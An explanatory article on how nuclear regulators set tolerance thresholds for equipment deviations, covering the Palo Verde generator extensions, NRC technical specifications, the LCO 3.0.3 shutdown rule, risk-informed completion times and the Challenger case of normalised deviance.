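# Tolerance thresholds for procedure violations: when a safety-critical automated system must be halted

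## What it means to tolerate a violation

Operators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants must follow written rules about the condition of their equipment and the procedures they use. Most of these rules let operators continue for a limited time after a limited violation while someone corrects it, but require a stronger response if the violation grows, lasts too long or coincides with others. A *tolerance threshold* is the point at which a stronger response becomes mandatory, and the strongest response is to stop. Nuclear power has the most detailed written scheme of this kind, which a breakdown at an American reactor illustrates.

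On 15 December 2016, the engine of an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona failed during a scheduled test and threw out large quantities of oil and metal, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. These generators power the safety systems if the plant loses its connection to the grid. Each Palo Verde reactor must have two, and staff must test them monthly, according to NS Energy's *NRC begins special inspection at Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*.

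The reactor kept running with one generator out of service. Its licence allowed this for ten days, as Lochbaum explained in *Nuclear Leaks* (2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group. The repair needed far longer. On 23 December, with two days left, the NRC raised the limit to 21 days, and after a second request it raised the limit to 62 days for this repair only. The reactor ran for 57 days in that state, and the NRC's own experts disagreed strongly over whether it should have, according to *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup Equipment Exploded*, a news story carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

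Several terms follow from the case. A *deviation* is any departure from a required condition or procedure, whether or not the rules allow it for a time; Unit 3 was in deviation from the moment the engine failed, though nobody had disobeyed anything. A *violation* is a deviation that the rules do not allow, including one that has outlasted its permitted time. Running on day nine was no violation. Running on day eleven would have been one, had the NRC not moved the threshold first. A *halt* takes the system out of service and into a state defined as safe, and a *false halt* stops a system that was acceptably safe to run. The experts who disagreed over Palo Verde were in effect disagreeing about whether a shutdown there would have been a false halt. (American regulation has a narrower use of the first term: in NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, a "deviation"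 is a departure from the documented requirements for certain safety-related components.)

A reactor's licence sets binding operating limits called *technical specifications*. These include *limiting conditions for operation*, the lowest level of equipment or performance required for the reactor to run normally. When a reactor does not meet one of these conditions, the NRC requires the owner to shut it down or to follow whatever remedial action the specifications permit, and only the second option tolerates the violation.

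### Four things a threshold can limit

A threshold such as "ten days with one generator out" limits how long a deviation lasts. Thresholds can also limit how severe a deviation is, how many occur, or how many exist at once. A system can easily stay within one of these limits while exceeding another.

Severity is the simplest basis for deciding whether to tolerate a violation. Reactors have safety limits on process variables to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity, and under the rule as the NRC (2012) published it, exceeding any of these limits, however briefly, means shutting down. For less severe violations, the required response depends on the degree. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a model text for reactors built by Westinghouse, a generator should have seven days' fuel in its storage tank. If the tank holds less than seven days' fuel but more than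 six, operators have 48 hours to top it up. If it holds less than that, they must immediately treat the generator as out of service.

A limit on duration normally starts running when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant does not meet the condition, so a fault that went unnoticed for three weeks has used none of its permitted time.

A limit on the number of violations catches repeated short failures that a time limit misses. A generator that breaks down, returns to service after two days and breaks down again a week later can go on doing this indefinitely without exceeding a ten-day limit. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handles repetition partly by judgement. Its guide for inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, includes recurrence and the time a breach went unnoticed among the factors that determine how seriously to take a reported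 breach.

The last dimension is the number of simultaneous deviations. Westinghouse reactors have accumulators, pressurised tanks that force water into the core if the cooling system loses pressure. In an older set of specifications, the NRC gave operators a specific remedy for one accumulator out of service but none for two, so a second failure triggered a general order to shut down. Many rules tie the number of deviations to duration. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the NRC permitted seven more days of operation with one diesel generator broken, but only if the cooling equipment connected to the other generator was working. In an example from ONR's guide, a plant that normally needs all four emergency feed pumps might run on three for perhaps 24 hours, and on two for a shorter period, before a controlled shutdown.

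Two invented records show how much depends on the choice of test. Each covers 90 days at a plant with four emergency pumps. A deviation is any period in which a pump delivers less than its required flow. Plant A had five 12-hour deviations, two of which overlapped. Plant B had one 60-hour deviation.

| What the threshold limits | Illustrative threshold | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No shortfall above 10% of required flow | Worst was 8%: passes | 30%: fails |
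| Number | No more than three in 90 days | Five: fails | One: passes |
| Duration | None longer than 24 hours | 12 hours: passes | 60 hours: fails |
| Number at once | No more than one pump at a time | Two: fails | One: passes |

Both plants accumulated 60 hours of degraded pump time, but a regulator using only one of these tests would halt one plant and let the other keep running. The table is also not enough to determine which plant was in more danger. That depends on how much flow an accident would require and on whether Plant A's five faults had a common cause. If they did, the overlap was probably not a coincidence.

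### Strict thresholds and loose ones

Any tolerance threshold can lead to two kinds of error: false halts, which stop a system that could safely have continued, and missed halts, which leave a system running when it should have stopped. With the same evidence, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better tests and inspections can reduce both.

A false halt at a reactor loses electricity and also carries some risk, because shutting down is not free of danger. ONR treats the permitted time as a balance between that risk and the risk of carrying on. Sometimes, though, a strict limit causes almost no disruption. ONR gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, which analysis shows to be safe with four canisters inside but cannot show to be safe with five. The everyday limit should then be one canister, provided the work never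 needs more, with further safeguards against having more than two. If the work did need two, a limit of one would cause constant stoppages, and people would soon look for ways around it.

Apart from reducing costs, leniency may encourage honest reporting. If recording a fault means stopping production, whoever finds the fault has a reason not to record it. This argument is plausible, but ONR does not make it. ONR warns against setting reporting thresholds so low that routine variation generates needless reports, but the reason it gives is the administrative burden. It also says that a breach does not normally lead to prosecution, and that enforcement depends on the hazard, the degree of lost control and the operator's culpability. This policy should weaken the motive to conceal faults, whatever the threshold.

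The danger of a loose threshold is better documented. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, but managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan went to the archives expecting misconduct and found people following their own procedures. Her *System Effects* describes warnings that were easy to explain away. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, suggesting that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents arose in circumstances so odd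 that nobody expected them again, and eventually erosion became so common that it seemed to be predicted behaviour. Formal launch reviews relied on the project engineers' own analysis and approved it each time. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but the organisation's structure obscured its seriousness from those responsible for oversight.

NASA had a working threshold for severity, one of the four dimensions. It always stopped flights for an obvious threat to the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It had nothing comparable for repetition. In Vaughan's summary, the presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's tracking system singled out only anomalies outside the existing database, so a problem counted for less the more often it occurred. The pattern returned with the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its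 wing. Foam may have come loose on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003).

NASA needed more than a strict count of anomalies. The shuttle was an experimental craft, and every mission produced anomalies in many of its parts. A rule that grounded the fleet after the third anomaly of any kind would have ended the programme within a few flights. A useful count would have had to single out the O-rings, which would have required much of the understanding that the engineers lacked.

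The extensions at Palo Verde can be compared with NASA's launch decisions. The plant's owner, Arizona Public Service, had earlier asked to raise the limit from 72 hours to ten days in *Proposed Changes to Technical Specifications 3.8.1, 3.8.3, and 3.4.9*. So the permitted time for one broken generator went from three days to ten, then 21, then 62. Two differences favour the NRC: the last two extensions applied to a single repair, and each required a written request to an outside regulator. But NASA's launch reviews were also formal and adversarial, so paperwork alone is weak protection. A series of such extensions, each citing the one before as precedent, would be a stronger sign of drift, but one case cannot establish that.

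### Standby equipment, reactor modes and core damage

Most of the equipment in these examples is on standby for an accident. Designers install it in duplicate so that the plant can survive the accident and one further breakdown. Engineers call this the single-failure criterion, and the NRC (1986) explained to its inspectors that most limiting conditions require duplicate systems to satisfy it. If one generator breaks, the plant is therefore still protected but has no backup. A system counts as "operable" only if it can perform its safety function and the power, cooling, lubrication and controls it depends on can support it. A working pump with no emergency power supply may not count as operable.

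Halting a reactor means moving it through a series of *modes*. The table lists the modes in the NRC's standard text for Westinghouse reactors. Individual plants may substitute their own temperatures.

| Mode | Name | Chain reaction (k) | Power | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | No limit in the definition |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | No limit in the definition |
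| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | None from the chain reaction | 350°F (177°C) or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | None from the chain reaction | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | None from the chain reaction | 200°F (93°C) or less |

The symbol k is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction sustains itself when k is exactly 1 and dies away when k is below 1. A sixth mode, refuelling, begins when workers loosen the bolts on the reactor vessel's lid. The reactor is not fully off in any mode. Even in mode 5, the fuel gives off heat from radioactive decay, which pumps must carry away.

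If operators cannot repair broken equipment in time, they must bring the reactor to a mode that does not require it. The standard text requires two diesel generators in modes 1 to 4 but only one in mode 5, so a plant with one broken generator complies again once it reaches mode 5, cold shutdown.

Engineers usually compare the risks of a broken generator, a leaking valve and a low fuel tank using *core damage frequency*, the estimated yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core. A frequency of one in 100,000 per year would mean one such accident, on average, in 100,000 years of operation by reactors in that condition. That rate is too low to observe at a single plant, so analysts calculate it by listing the events that could start an accident, estimating how often each occurs, and multiplying by the chance that the equipment meant to stop it fails. The frequency is higher with one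 generator broken than with both available, and the extra chance of an accident, the *added core damage probability*, grows with every day the repair takes.

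## How nuclear technical specifications move from repair to shutdown

The NRC sets out what a reactor's technical specifications must contain in 10 CFR 50.36, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The owner derives the limits from the plant's safety analysis, a study of how the reactor would behave in accidents. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which the specifications then impose as a limit.

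The regulation produces several layers of control. The examples below come from the NRC's standard text for Westinghouse plants.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Process variables that protect the barriers containing radioactivity | Coolant pressure no higher than 2,735 pounds per square inch |
| Automatic protection settings | Readings at which equipment acts without waiting for an operator | The setpoints that trigger a reactor trip |
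| Limiting conditions for operation | The lowest level of equipment or performance for normal running | Two working diesel generators |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests and inspections that check the plant against its limiting conditions | Starting each generator every 31 days |
| Design features | Fixed characteristics of the plant | The site, the core and fuel storage |
| Administrative controls | How the owner organises and staffs the plant | Staff qualifications, procedures and reporting |

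Automatic protection works in seconds. When a reading passes a trip setpoint, the system cuts power to the coils that hold up the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The rods must then fall almost to the bottom of their travel within 2.2 seconds. Operators have no time to weigh a repair against a shutdown. They make that choice with limiting conditions, where they usually have hours or days.

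The standard text is a template, and only the specifications in a plant's own licence are binding. Owners originally wrote their own specifications for each plant, which the NRC says varied greatly in content and in how owners and inspectors interpreted them. The agency began a standardisation programme in the 1970s and issued the present format in the 1990s. Revision 5 of the Westinghouse text dates from September 2021, and the NRC maintains a version that adds the generic changes it has approved since. NuScale, which designs small modular reactors, has used the format for its new US460 plant, according to the NRC's review of that design. Plants can still obtain different limits by amending their licences, as Palo Verde did for its generators.

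### Breaching a safety limit

Westinghouse plants have safety limits on the fuel as well as on coolant pressure. The temperature at the centre of the fuel must stay below 5,080°F (about 2,800°C), a limit that falls as the fuel ages. The heat flow at which steam would blanket the fuel and stop water from cooling it must also be at least 1.17 times the actual heat flow.

If any of these limits is exceeded while the reactor is in mode 1 or 2, the NRC gives operators one hour to bring the variable back within its limit and reach mode 3, hot standby. Operators must still shut the reactor down if they correct the variable. If the coolant pressure is too high when the reactor is already in mode 3, 4 or 5, operators have five minutes to reduce it. The owner must then notify the NRC, review what happened and record the results. The reactor cannot restart until the agency formally authorises it (Lochbaum,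 *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, 2013).

An unmet limiting condition has much milder consequences than a breached safety limit. Operators follow the remedial actions in the specification, and if they repair the equipment in time, the reactor keeps running and nobody has to authorise a restart. The consequences differ because a reactor with one broken generator has lost a backup, while excess pressure in a reactor may already be damaging a barrier.

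Even for safety limits, the strict response applies only to reactors. In the 2012 edition of the same regulation, the NRC generally let the operator of a fuel reprocessing plant respond to a breach by taking the corrective action in its specifications or by shutting down only the affected part of the process.

### One broken generator, hour by hour

Each specification begins with the limiting condition and the modes in which it applies. A three-column table of actions follows. A *condition* is a way the plant can fail to meet the limiting condition, a *required action* is what operators must then do, and a *completion time* is how long they have to do it.

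The specification "AC Sources - Operating", numbered 3.8.1, covers the alternating-current power that safety equipment needs. In modes 1 to 4, a plant must have two separate circuits from the electricity grid and two diesel generators. (Some plants must also have working load sequencers, which connect equipment to a generator in stages. The standard text allows 12 hours to repair one.)

Suppose a generator fails a test and the senior operator on shift declares it inoperable at 08:00 on Monday. The NRC's standard text would set the following timetable.

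| Deadline | What operators must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Checked that both grid circuits are correctly connected and have power, to be repeated every 8 hours |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Established that the other generator does not share the fault, or started it to show that it works |
| Thursday 08:00 | Repaired the broken generator |
| Thursday 14:00 | If the repair is unfinished, reached mode 3 |
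| Thursday 20:00 | If the repair is still unfinished, reached mode 4 |

The early deadlines require operators to check that everything else still works, because the 72 hours are tolerable only if it does. A bad batch of fuel or a defective part could disable both generators, so operators who spent three days repairing one without checking the other might have no working emergency generator.

Operators who miss a check must start shutting down the reactor, just as they must if they miss the repair deadline. If they forgot to inspect the grid circuits, they can stop the shutdown once they have done the inspection, provided the 72 hours allowed for repair have not run out.

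Another action covers faults elsewhere in the plant. For example, a plant might have two identical cooling pumps, one connected to each generator, with generator A broken and pump B under repair. Pump A still runs on grid power, but if the grid failed, the plant would have neither pump. Four hours after discovering this combination, operators must declare pump A inoperable as well. Both pumps then count as lost, and the pumps' own specification applies, probably with a much shorter deadline. Operators have 24 hours to make the equivalent declaration if the missing supply is one grid circuit, and 12 hours if both grid circuits are out.

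Without a limit on this reasoning, one fault in a support system could put dozens of other systems into deviation at once. The NRC therefore has a general rule that operators follow only the actions for the failed support system, unless an evaluation finds that the plant has completely lost a safety function.

### More failures, less time

The time allowed falls sharply as more power sources fail.

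| Sources out of service | Time allowed | What the crew must restore |
|---|---|---|
| One grid circuit | 72 hours | The circuit |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours | The generator |
| Both grid circuits | 24 hours | One circuit |
| One grid circuit and one generator | 12 hours | Either of them |
| Both generators | 2 hours | One generator |
| Three or four sources | None | Shutdown begins under a general rule, LCO 3.0.3 |

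Every pair of failures has a shorter limit than any single failure, but the longest limit for a pair is twelve times the shortest. The limit therefore depends on which sources are lost as well as how many. This is probably because a plant without its grid circuits still has two independent generators under its own control, whereas a plant without its generators would lose all alternating-current supply for its safety systems if the grid failed.

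Some plants have adopted a programme that lets them calculate longer repair times from the risk, up to a maximum of 30 days.

Fixing one of two broken sources does not reset the time allowed for the other. If generator A fails on Monday morning and generator B on Wednesday morning, the crew has two hours to restore one of them. If they restore B, the deadline for A is still Thursday morning.

If the crew restores A first, generator B will have been out of service for only a short time, and the NRC allows an extension in this case. The new deadline is the earlier of two times: the original deadline plus 24 hours, or the full completion time counted from the second failure. Suppose A fails at hour 0, B fails at hour 40 and the crew restores A at hour 41. The original deadline plus 24 hours is hour 96, and 72 hours after B's failure is hour 112. B must therefore be working by hour 96, which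 gives the crew 56 hours to repair it instead of 72.

The standard text also has a method that times each failed component separately. Suppose a specification allows four hours to repair any inoperable valve, and valves fail at hours 0, 2 and 3. Under the usual method, one period covers all three valves and starts with the first failure, so the crew has until hour 4, with a possible extension if they fix the first valve. If the specification has a note allowing separate entry for each valve, the deadlines are hours 4, 6 and 7.

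Completion times also roughly indicate how important each piece of equipment is. Lochbaum gave the example of a plant that needed three atmospheric dump valves, which release steam if pressure in the steam pipes rises too high. All three could be out of service for 24 hours, so he concluded that they mattered less to safety than the accumulators. By the same reasoning, losing both diesel generators, which has a two-hour limit, is far more serious than losing all the dump valves. These comparisons work best within one plant, because a licence amendment can change a limit without any change in the equipment.

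### Running indefinitely with a deviation

The NRC's rules for control rods include a case in which the plant may keep running without correcting the deviation, so not every required action ends in a repair or a shutdown.

Operators move control rods in groups, and each rod should stay within 12 steps of its group's intended position. If one rod is out of line, operators have an hour to verify that the reactor could still be shut down with enough margin, or to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, to restore that margin. Within two hours they must reduce power to 75% or less. They must also check the margin every 12 hours, measure how power is distributed in the core within 72 hours, and confirm within five days that the safety analysis remains valid for running in this state. They can do all this without realigning the rod. The lower power makes the deviation acceptable, and they can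 keep running for as long as the analysis supports it.

The reactor must be in mode 3 within six hours if more than one rod is out of line or any rod is inoperable. For some deviations, the NRC gives no repair time. For example, if the water in the steam system is too radioactive, operators must bring the reactor to mode 3 within six hours and mode 5 within 36, unless the radioactivity falls back within its limit first.

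Whether the reactor is already running also matters. An operating plant can continue for 72 hours with a broken generator, but a plant in cold shutdown with the same fault cannot start up. The NRC generally lets a plant enter a mode with a limiting condition unmet if the required actions would allow it to operate there indefinitely, or if a risk assessment supports it. A broken generator does not meet the first criterion because of the 72-hour limit, and the specification expressly rules out risk assessments for generators. This difference makes sense if stopping has drawbacks, because a running plant would have to shut down to get away from the deviation, while a plant that is already shut down can wait.

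### The default shutdown rule

No set of specifications can include an action for every combination of faults, so *LCO 3.0.3* is the rule for whatever the other actions do not cover. It applies if the plant does not meet a limiting condition and the specification has no action for that situation, as with the second failed accumulator described earlier. It also applies if operators have not carried out the specified actions, or if an action sends them to LCO 3.0.3 directly, as it does after the loss of three power sources.

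From that point, operators have one hour to begin taking the reactor out of the modes in which the limiting condition applies. They must reach:

- mode 3, hot standby, within 7 hours
- mode 4, hot shutdown, within 13 hours
- mode 5, cold shutdown, within 37 hours

All three time limits run from entry into LCO 3.0.3, so a crew that reaches mode 3 after four hours has 33 hours left to reach mode 5. LCO 3.0.3 allows an hour more for each mode than the 6, 12 and 36 hours usual elsewhere in the standard text. A plant that has lost three power sources therefore gets an hour longer to reach mode 3 than one that has run out of time to repair a single generator. The extra hour is presumably for preparation, because a crew that has just lost three sources has had no time to plan a shutdown, while a crew with a broken generator has had three days.

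Operators can stop the shutdown if they repair enough that the specification allows time to fix the rest. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and its specification allows seven days to repair one but has no action for the loss of both. When the second pump fails, operators enter LCO 3.0.3, which requires a shutdown. If they restore either pump before the first pump's seven days have passed, they can stop shutting down and use the remaining time to repair the other.

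The rule also has exceptions where a shutdown would achieve nothing. If workers put a used fuel assembly in the wrong part of the storage pool, the NRC requires them to start moving it immediately, but exempts the plant from LCO 3.0.3. Stopping the reactor would do nothing for an assembly that is no longer in it. ("Immediately" has a defined meaning here: operators should act without delay and in a controlled manner.)

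### When a deviation becomes a violation

A plant that does not meet a limiting condition still complies with its licence as long as it is carrying out the required actions on time. In the standard text, LCO 3.0.1 requires plants to meet their limiting conditions except as LCO 3.0.2 and a few other rules provide. LCO 3.0.2 requires operators who discover that a condition is unmet to meet the required actions instead. If one of two required generators is out of service, for example, operators have 72 hours to repair it and must meanwhile check the grid circuits and test the other generator. The NRC's training manual describes completion times as allowances for finishing an action while maintaining compliance.

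The principle still holds after the repair time has run out. In the example above, the 72 hours end at 08:00 on Thursday. If the generator is still broken then, the specification has a condition that gives the crew until 14:00 to reach mode 3. They are complying as long as they shut down on schedule, but if the reactor is still in mode 1 at 15:00, they have committed a violation. Likewise, Palo Verde would have committed a violation only by running past the time allowed for shutting down, not by reaching the end of its ten days.

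A plant can stay in compliance indefinitely without meeting its limiting condition. When the repair time for a power source expires, Revision 5 has the plant shut down to mode 4, where the limiting condition still requires two generators. The plant can stay there with only one because it is following its required actions. The NRC has approved similar changes for other reactor types, letting them stop at a hotter stage of shutdown instead of cooling down fully.

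A record without violations is therefore weak evidence of how long a plant has run with reduced protection, especially since repeated short breakdowns can each stay within the time limit. The NRC does require administrative controls to prevent one version of this problem, in which operators alternate between conditions without ever having all the required equipment working at the same time.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the safety of its own nuclear facilities, including those that make and maintain weapons, has tried to put the boundary into a short list. Its guide to technical safety requirements, the equivalent of technical specifications, gives four circumstances that count as a violation:

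- exceeding a safety limit
- failing to complete a required action in time after exceeding a control setting or not meeting a limiting condition
- failing to perform a surveillance test in time
- failing to comply with an administrative control

Failing to meet a limiting condition is not on the list, and it becomes a violation only when the response is late. The treatment of overdue tests is stricter than the NRC's. Under the NRC's standard text, operators normally get more time to carry out a missed test before they must treat the limiting condition as unmet.

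DOE's list is clear but not binding. *Violations of the Nuclear Safety Basis* (Heffner, Sautman and colleagues, 2020), written for the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, examined how the department's sites used the list. Federal rules required contractors to report every violation of a technical safety requirement but did not define one. The definition appeared only in the guide, so most sites said they were free to develop alternatives. Heffner and colleagues found that sites disagreed about what counted as a violation and when to declare one. Some practices could have let a facility operate outside its approved safety analysis indefinitely. They blamed the lack of clear requirements rather than the staff, who they said were focused on safety.

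They also found a gap in the list. Most sites used a 1994 standard that let contractors leave some assumptions in their safety analysis out of the technical safety requirements. A facility could then contradict one of those assumptions, and so operate outside its safety analysis, without committing any of the four listed violations. The investigators thought that any operation outside the approved safety analysis should count as a violation. Facilities would still have their repair times, because the approved analysis includes the technical safety requirements and the actions they permit.

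### The British approach

British operating rules avoid this gap, at least as written. A condition of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, and to identify the limits needed to keep it safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the condition to every explicit or implied limit in the safety case, even if the operator has not labelled it an operating rule.

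The two systems look much alike in day-to-day operation. Britain imported technical specifications from the United States with the Sizewell B reactor and later extended them to its advanced gas-cooled reactors. Operators can choose another format, but British power stations have generally used this one. ONR describes the permitted departures as a "temporary, controlled derogation" from the limits, with actions and completion times for returning to normal.

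ONR is more cautious than the NRC about complexity. It tells inspectors to prefer simple rules and avoid complex logic where possible. The American specification for power sources has up to eight conditions, most with several deadlines, and would be hard to reconcile with that advice. ONR accepts that technical specifications can become complicated, and suggests that plants give operators access to an expert who can resolve confusion between conditions.

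The larger difference is that British operators have a separate legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and following the operating rules does not by itself show that they have done so. An American crew that repairs a generator in the 71st hour has met its technical specifications. A British crew that could safely finish a repair in six hours would have difficulty justifying 24, even if the rules allowed it.

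## How the permitted time is calculated from risk

A plant usually has 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, a limit set without a formula. The NRC bases its fixed completion times on operating experience, some insight into risk, and engineering judgement, according to its *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template its staff use to assess licence changes.

The completion times also seem to be based on judgement. They are normally 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours, or 7 or 14 days. The NRC tells owners who want to change a completion time to keep to these values, which simplify scheduling and auditing. A calculation would be unlikely to give exactly 72 hours for both a lost generator and a lost grid circuit.

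Engineers who choose a limit by judgement have to weigh the time a repair needs against the chance that an accident happens first. If the limit is too short, the plant shuts down for a fault that its crew could have fixed, and the NRC accepts this as a reason for requesting a longer one. Risk analysts put the accident side of the comparison into a formula:

added core damage probability = (core damage frequency in the degraded state − baseline core damage frequency) × time in that state

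Both frequencies come from the plant's risk model, or *probabilistic risk assessment*. For example, a hypothetical plant might have a baseline core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) per year, which rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year with one generator out of service. The increase is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so a week in that state adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/365, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, to the probability of core damage.

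Analysts repeat the calculation for a *large early release*, an escape of radioactivity before people nearby have time to leave. They need both results because a fault in the containment building can make an accident far worse without changing the chance of core damage.

American owners use the formula in two ways. To justify a permanent change to a fixed limit, they can choose a time and calculate the added probability. They can also start from an acceptable probability and calculate how long the plant may run.

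### Lengthening a fixed time permanently

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers permanent changes. The current revision applies to test intervals as well as completion times and dates from January 2021, according to the notice of issue, NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

In the 2011 edition, the NRC had owners calculate the added probability by assuming that the equipment would be out of service for the whole proposed time and that everything else in the plant would be unavailable as often as usual. The result is an average, because when an owner applies to change its licence, nobody knows, for example, which pump will be under repair when the generator fails.

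Some combinations of outages could be much more dangerous than the average, so the NRC also expects owners to look for these and restrict them. Since nobody will think of every combination in advance, owners must have a programme for spotting any others during normal operation.

The NRC tells plant owners not to submit a request that relies on risk results alone, and it expects the request to be based on conventional engineering analysis. The permitted repair times must also be consistent with each other. For example, a plant should not have longer to repair several *trains*, the duplicate sets of equipment in a safety system, than to repair one.

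### Recalculating the time as the plant changes

The second method gives each outage its own limit, called a *risk-informed completion time*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the method in a 2006 guide, NEI 06-09, which the NRC approved with conditions in 2007. A template called TSTF-505 supplies the wording that owners add to their technical specifications.

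The fixed time remains in the specification, followed by the word "or" and a reference to the programme. A crew that can finish a repair within the fixed time needs no calculation. A crew that needs longer can calculate a limit from the equipment that is actually out of service, and must repair the fault within that limit or shut down. The NRC applies these limits:

| What the limit applies to | Core damage | Large early release |
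|---|---|---|
| Added probability during one outage | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Added probability at which extra precautions become compulsory | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Frequency that owners may not choose to exceed, even briefly | 1 × 10⁻³ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Long-run increase in frequency from using the programme | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
| Total frequency for the plant | 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year |

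No calculated time can exceed 30 days, however low the risk. For the invented plant, this maximum would apply only if the increase in core damage frequency were below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Above that, the plant would reach the limit on added probability first.

Because the formula multiplies risk by time, an owner could accept a very dangerous state for a few hours if there were no limit on frequency. For example, an increase of 1 × 10⁻² per year for eight hours adds only 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the budget. Under the limit, the owner may not enter such a state by choice, though a breakdown can still cause it.

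The calculation can lengthen a completion time but cannot shorten it. Suppose a breakdown raised the core damage frequency by 2 × 10⁻³ per year. The plant would use up its risk budget in less than two days, but a crew with a fixed completion time of 72 hours would still be allowed the full 72 hours. However, a separate NRC rule requires owners to assess and manage the added risk of maintenance work.

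### A worked risk budget

The table below follows the invented plant after a generator breaks down. The figures are illustrative, and for simplicity they cover only core damage.

| Day | Event | Increase in core damage frequency | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The generator fails | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 0% |
| 1.9 | Extra precautions become compulsory | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 10% |
| 3 | The fixed 72 hours end and the calculated time takes over | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 16% |
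| 10 | A second piece of equipment fails | 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 52% |
| 13.5 | The calculated time ends and shutdown begins | 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 100% |

At first, the crew has 1 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.053 years, or about 19 days. When the second failure occurs on day 10, 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ of the budget remains, and the plant starts using it up more than twice as fast. The crew then has about 3.5 days left instead of nine.

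Repairing the second item on day 12 returns the plant to the slower rate and moves the limit to about day 16, but it does not restore the budget already used.

Owners must recalculate before they take anything else out of service. After an unexpected failure, the NRC gives them 12 hours or the relevant fixed completion time, whichever is shorter, to recalculate. They do not have to recalculate after a change that reduces the risk, because the old limit is then stricter than necessary.

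The required precautions can include rescheduling other work, speeding up the repair, stopping work in the switchyard (which connects the plant to the grid), and keeping flammable material away from the working generator.

### The suspension of 2016

The NRC made the first version of TSTF-505 available to owners in March 2012. In November 2016, with five applications under review, the agency withdrew its approval because the template had left out many of the conditions that the NRC attached when it approved the method in 2007 (NRC, *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1*, 2016).

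Under those conditions, owners could use a calculated time to extend a repair deadline, but not to delay a shutdown that the specifications already required. The template allowed calculated times for such shutdowns too. For example, a plant that had lost three of its four power sources could have used one to delay the shutdown that LCO 3.0.3 required it to start.

The NRC was also concerned about equipment that no longer met its specification but could still perform the function assumed in the risk model. The template would have let owners use a calculated time when less than the full flow of emergency cooling water was available. The full flow is part of the plant's design analysis, and the NRC had said in 2007 that whatever still worked must meet the design analysis as well as the less demanding standard in the risk model.

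The agency's most striking example was the loss of both diesel generators. An owner could argue that the plant still had its safety function because the grid supplied power. Under the fixed limits, the argument made little difference, since the crew had two hours before shutdown instead of the usual one. Under the template, an owner who won the argument could have deliberately run the plant with both generators out for up to 30 days, depending on the calculated risk.

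A risk calculation can make a small ambiguity in the rules matter more. The original specifications were vague about what counted as losing a safety function, but the vagueness mattered little when only an hour depended on it.

The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), a joint body of the reactor owners' groups that had written the template, replied in a 2017 draft. It observed that most of the NRC's concerns were about systems with every train out of service. It asked the NRC to lift the suspension and proposed that owners leave those cases out of their applications while the industry developed a separate proposal for them. The draft listed more than 60 actions to omit for Westinghouse plants alone.

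A second version of TSTF-505, which followed in July 2018, does not allow owners to use a calculated time when a system can no longer perform its safety function. The fixed limit therefore still applies to a plant that loses both generators. An owner can apply to use the programme when both grid circuits are out, provided the generators alone can supply the safety equipment.

In 2016 the NRC suggested that further work might support extensions of up to 24 hours for lost safety functions. It still expected the method as a whole to reduce *transients*, the disturbances a plant goes through when its operating state changes suddenly, but it had not yet settled how owners would use the method.

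### When one breakdown may mean two

A breakdown in one generator is evidence that the other may be faulty too, because both may have the same defective part or the same bad fuel. Planned maintenance gives no such evidence. Engineers call failures that share a cause *common-cause failures*, and accounting for them can change the permitted time a great deal.

Suppose the invented plant's second generator would fail to start 2% of the time, and 5% of generator breakdowns have a cause that disables both machines. After one generator breaks down, the chance that the second fails is about 7%, which is 3.5 times the 2% that applies during planned maintenance. If every accident that contributes to the increase in risk involves losing both generators, the increase rises from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and the permitted time falls from 19 days to about five and a half.

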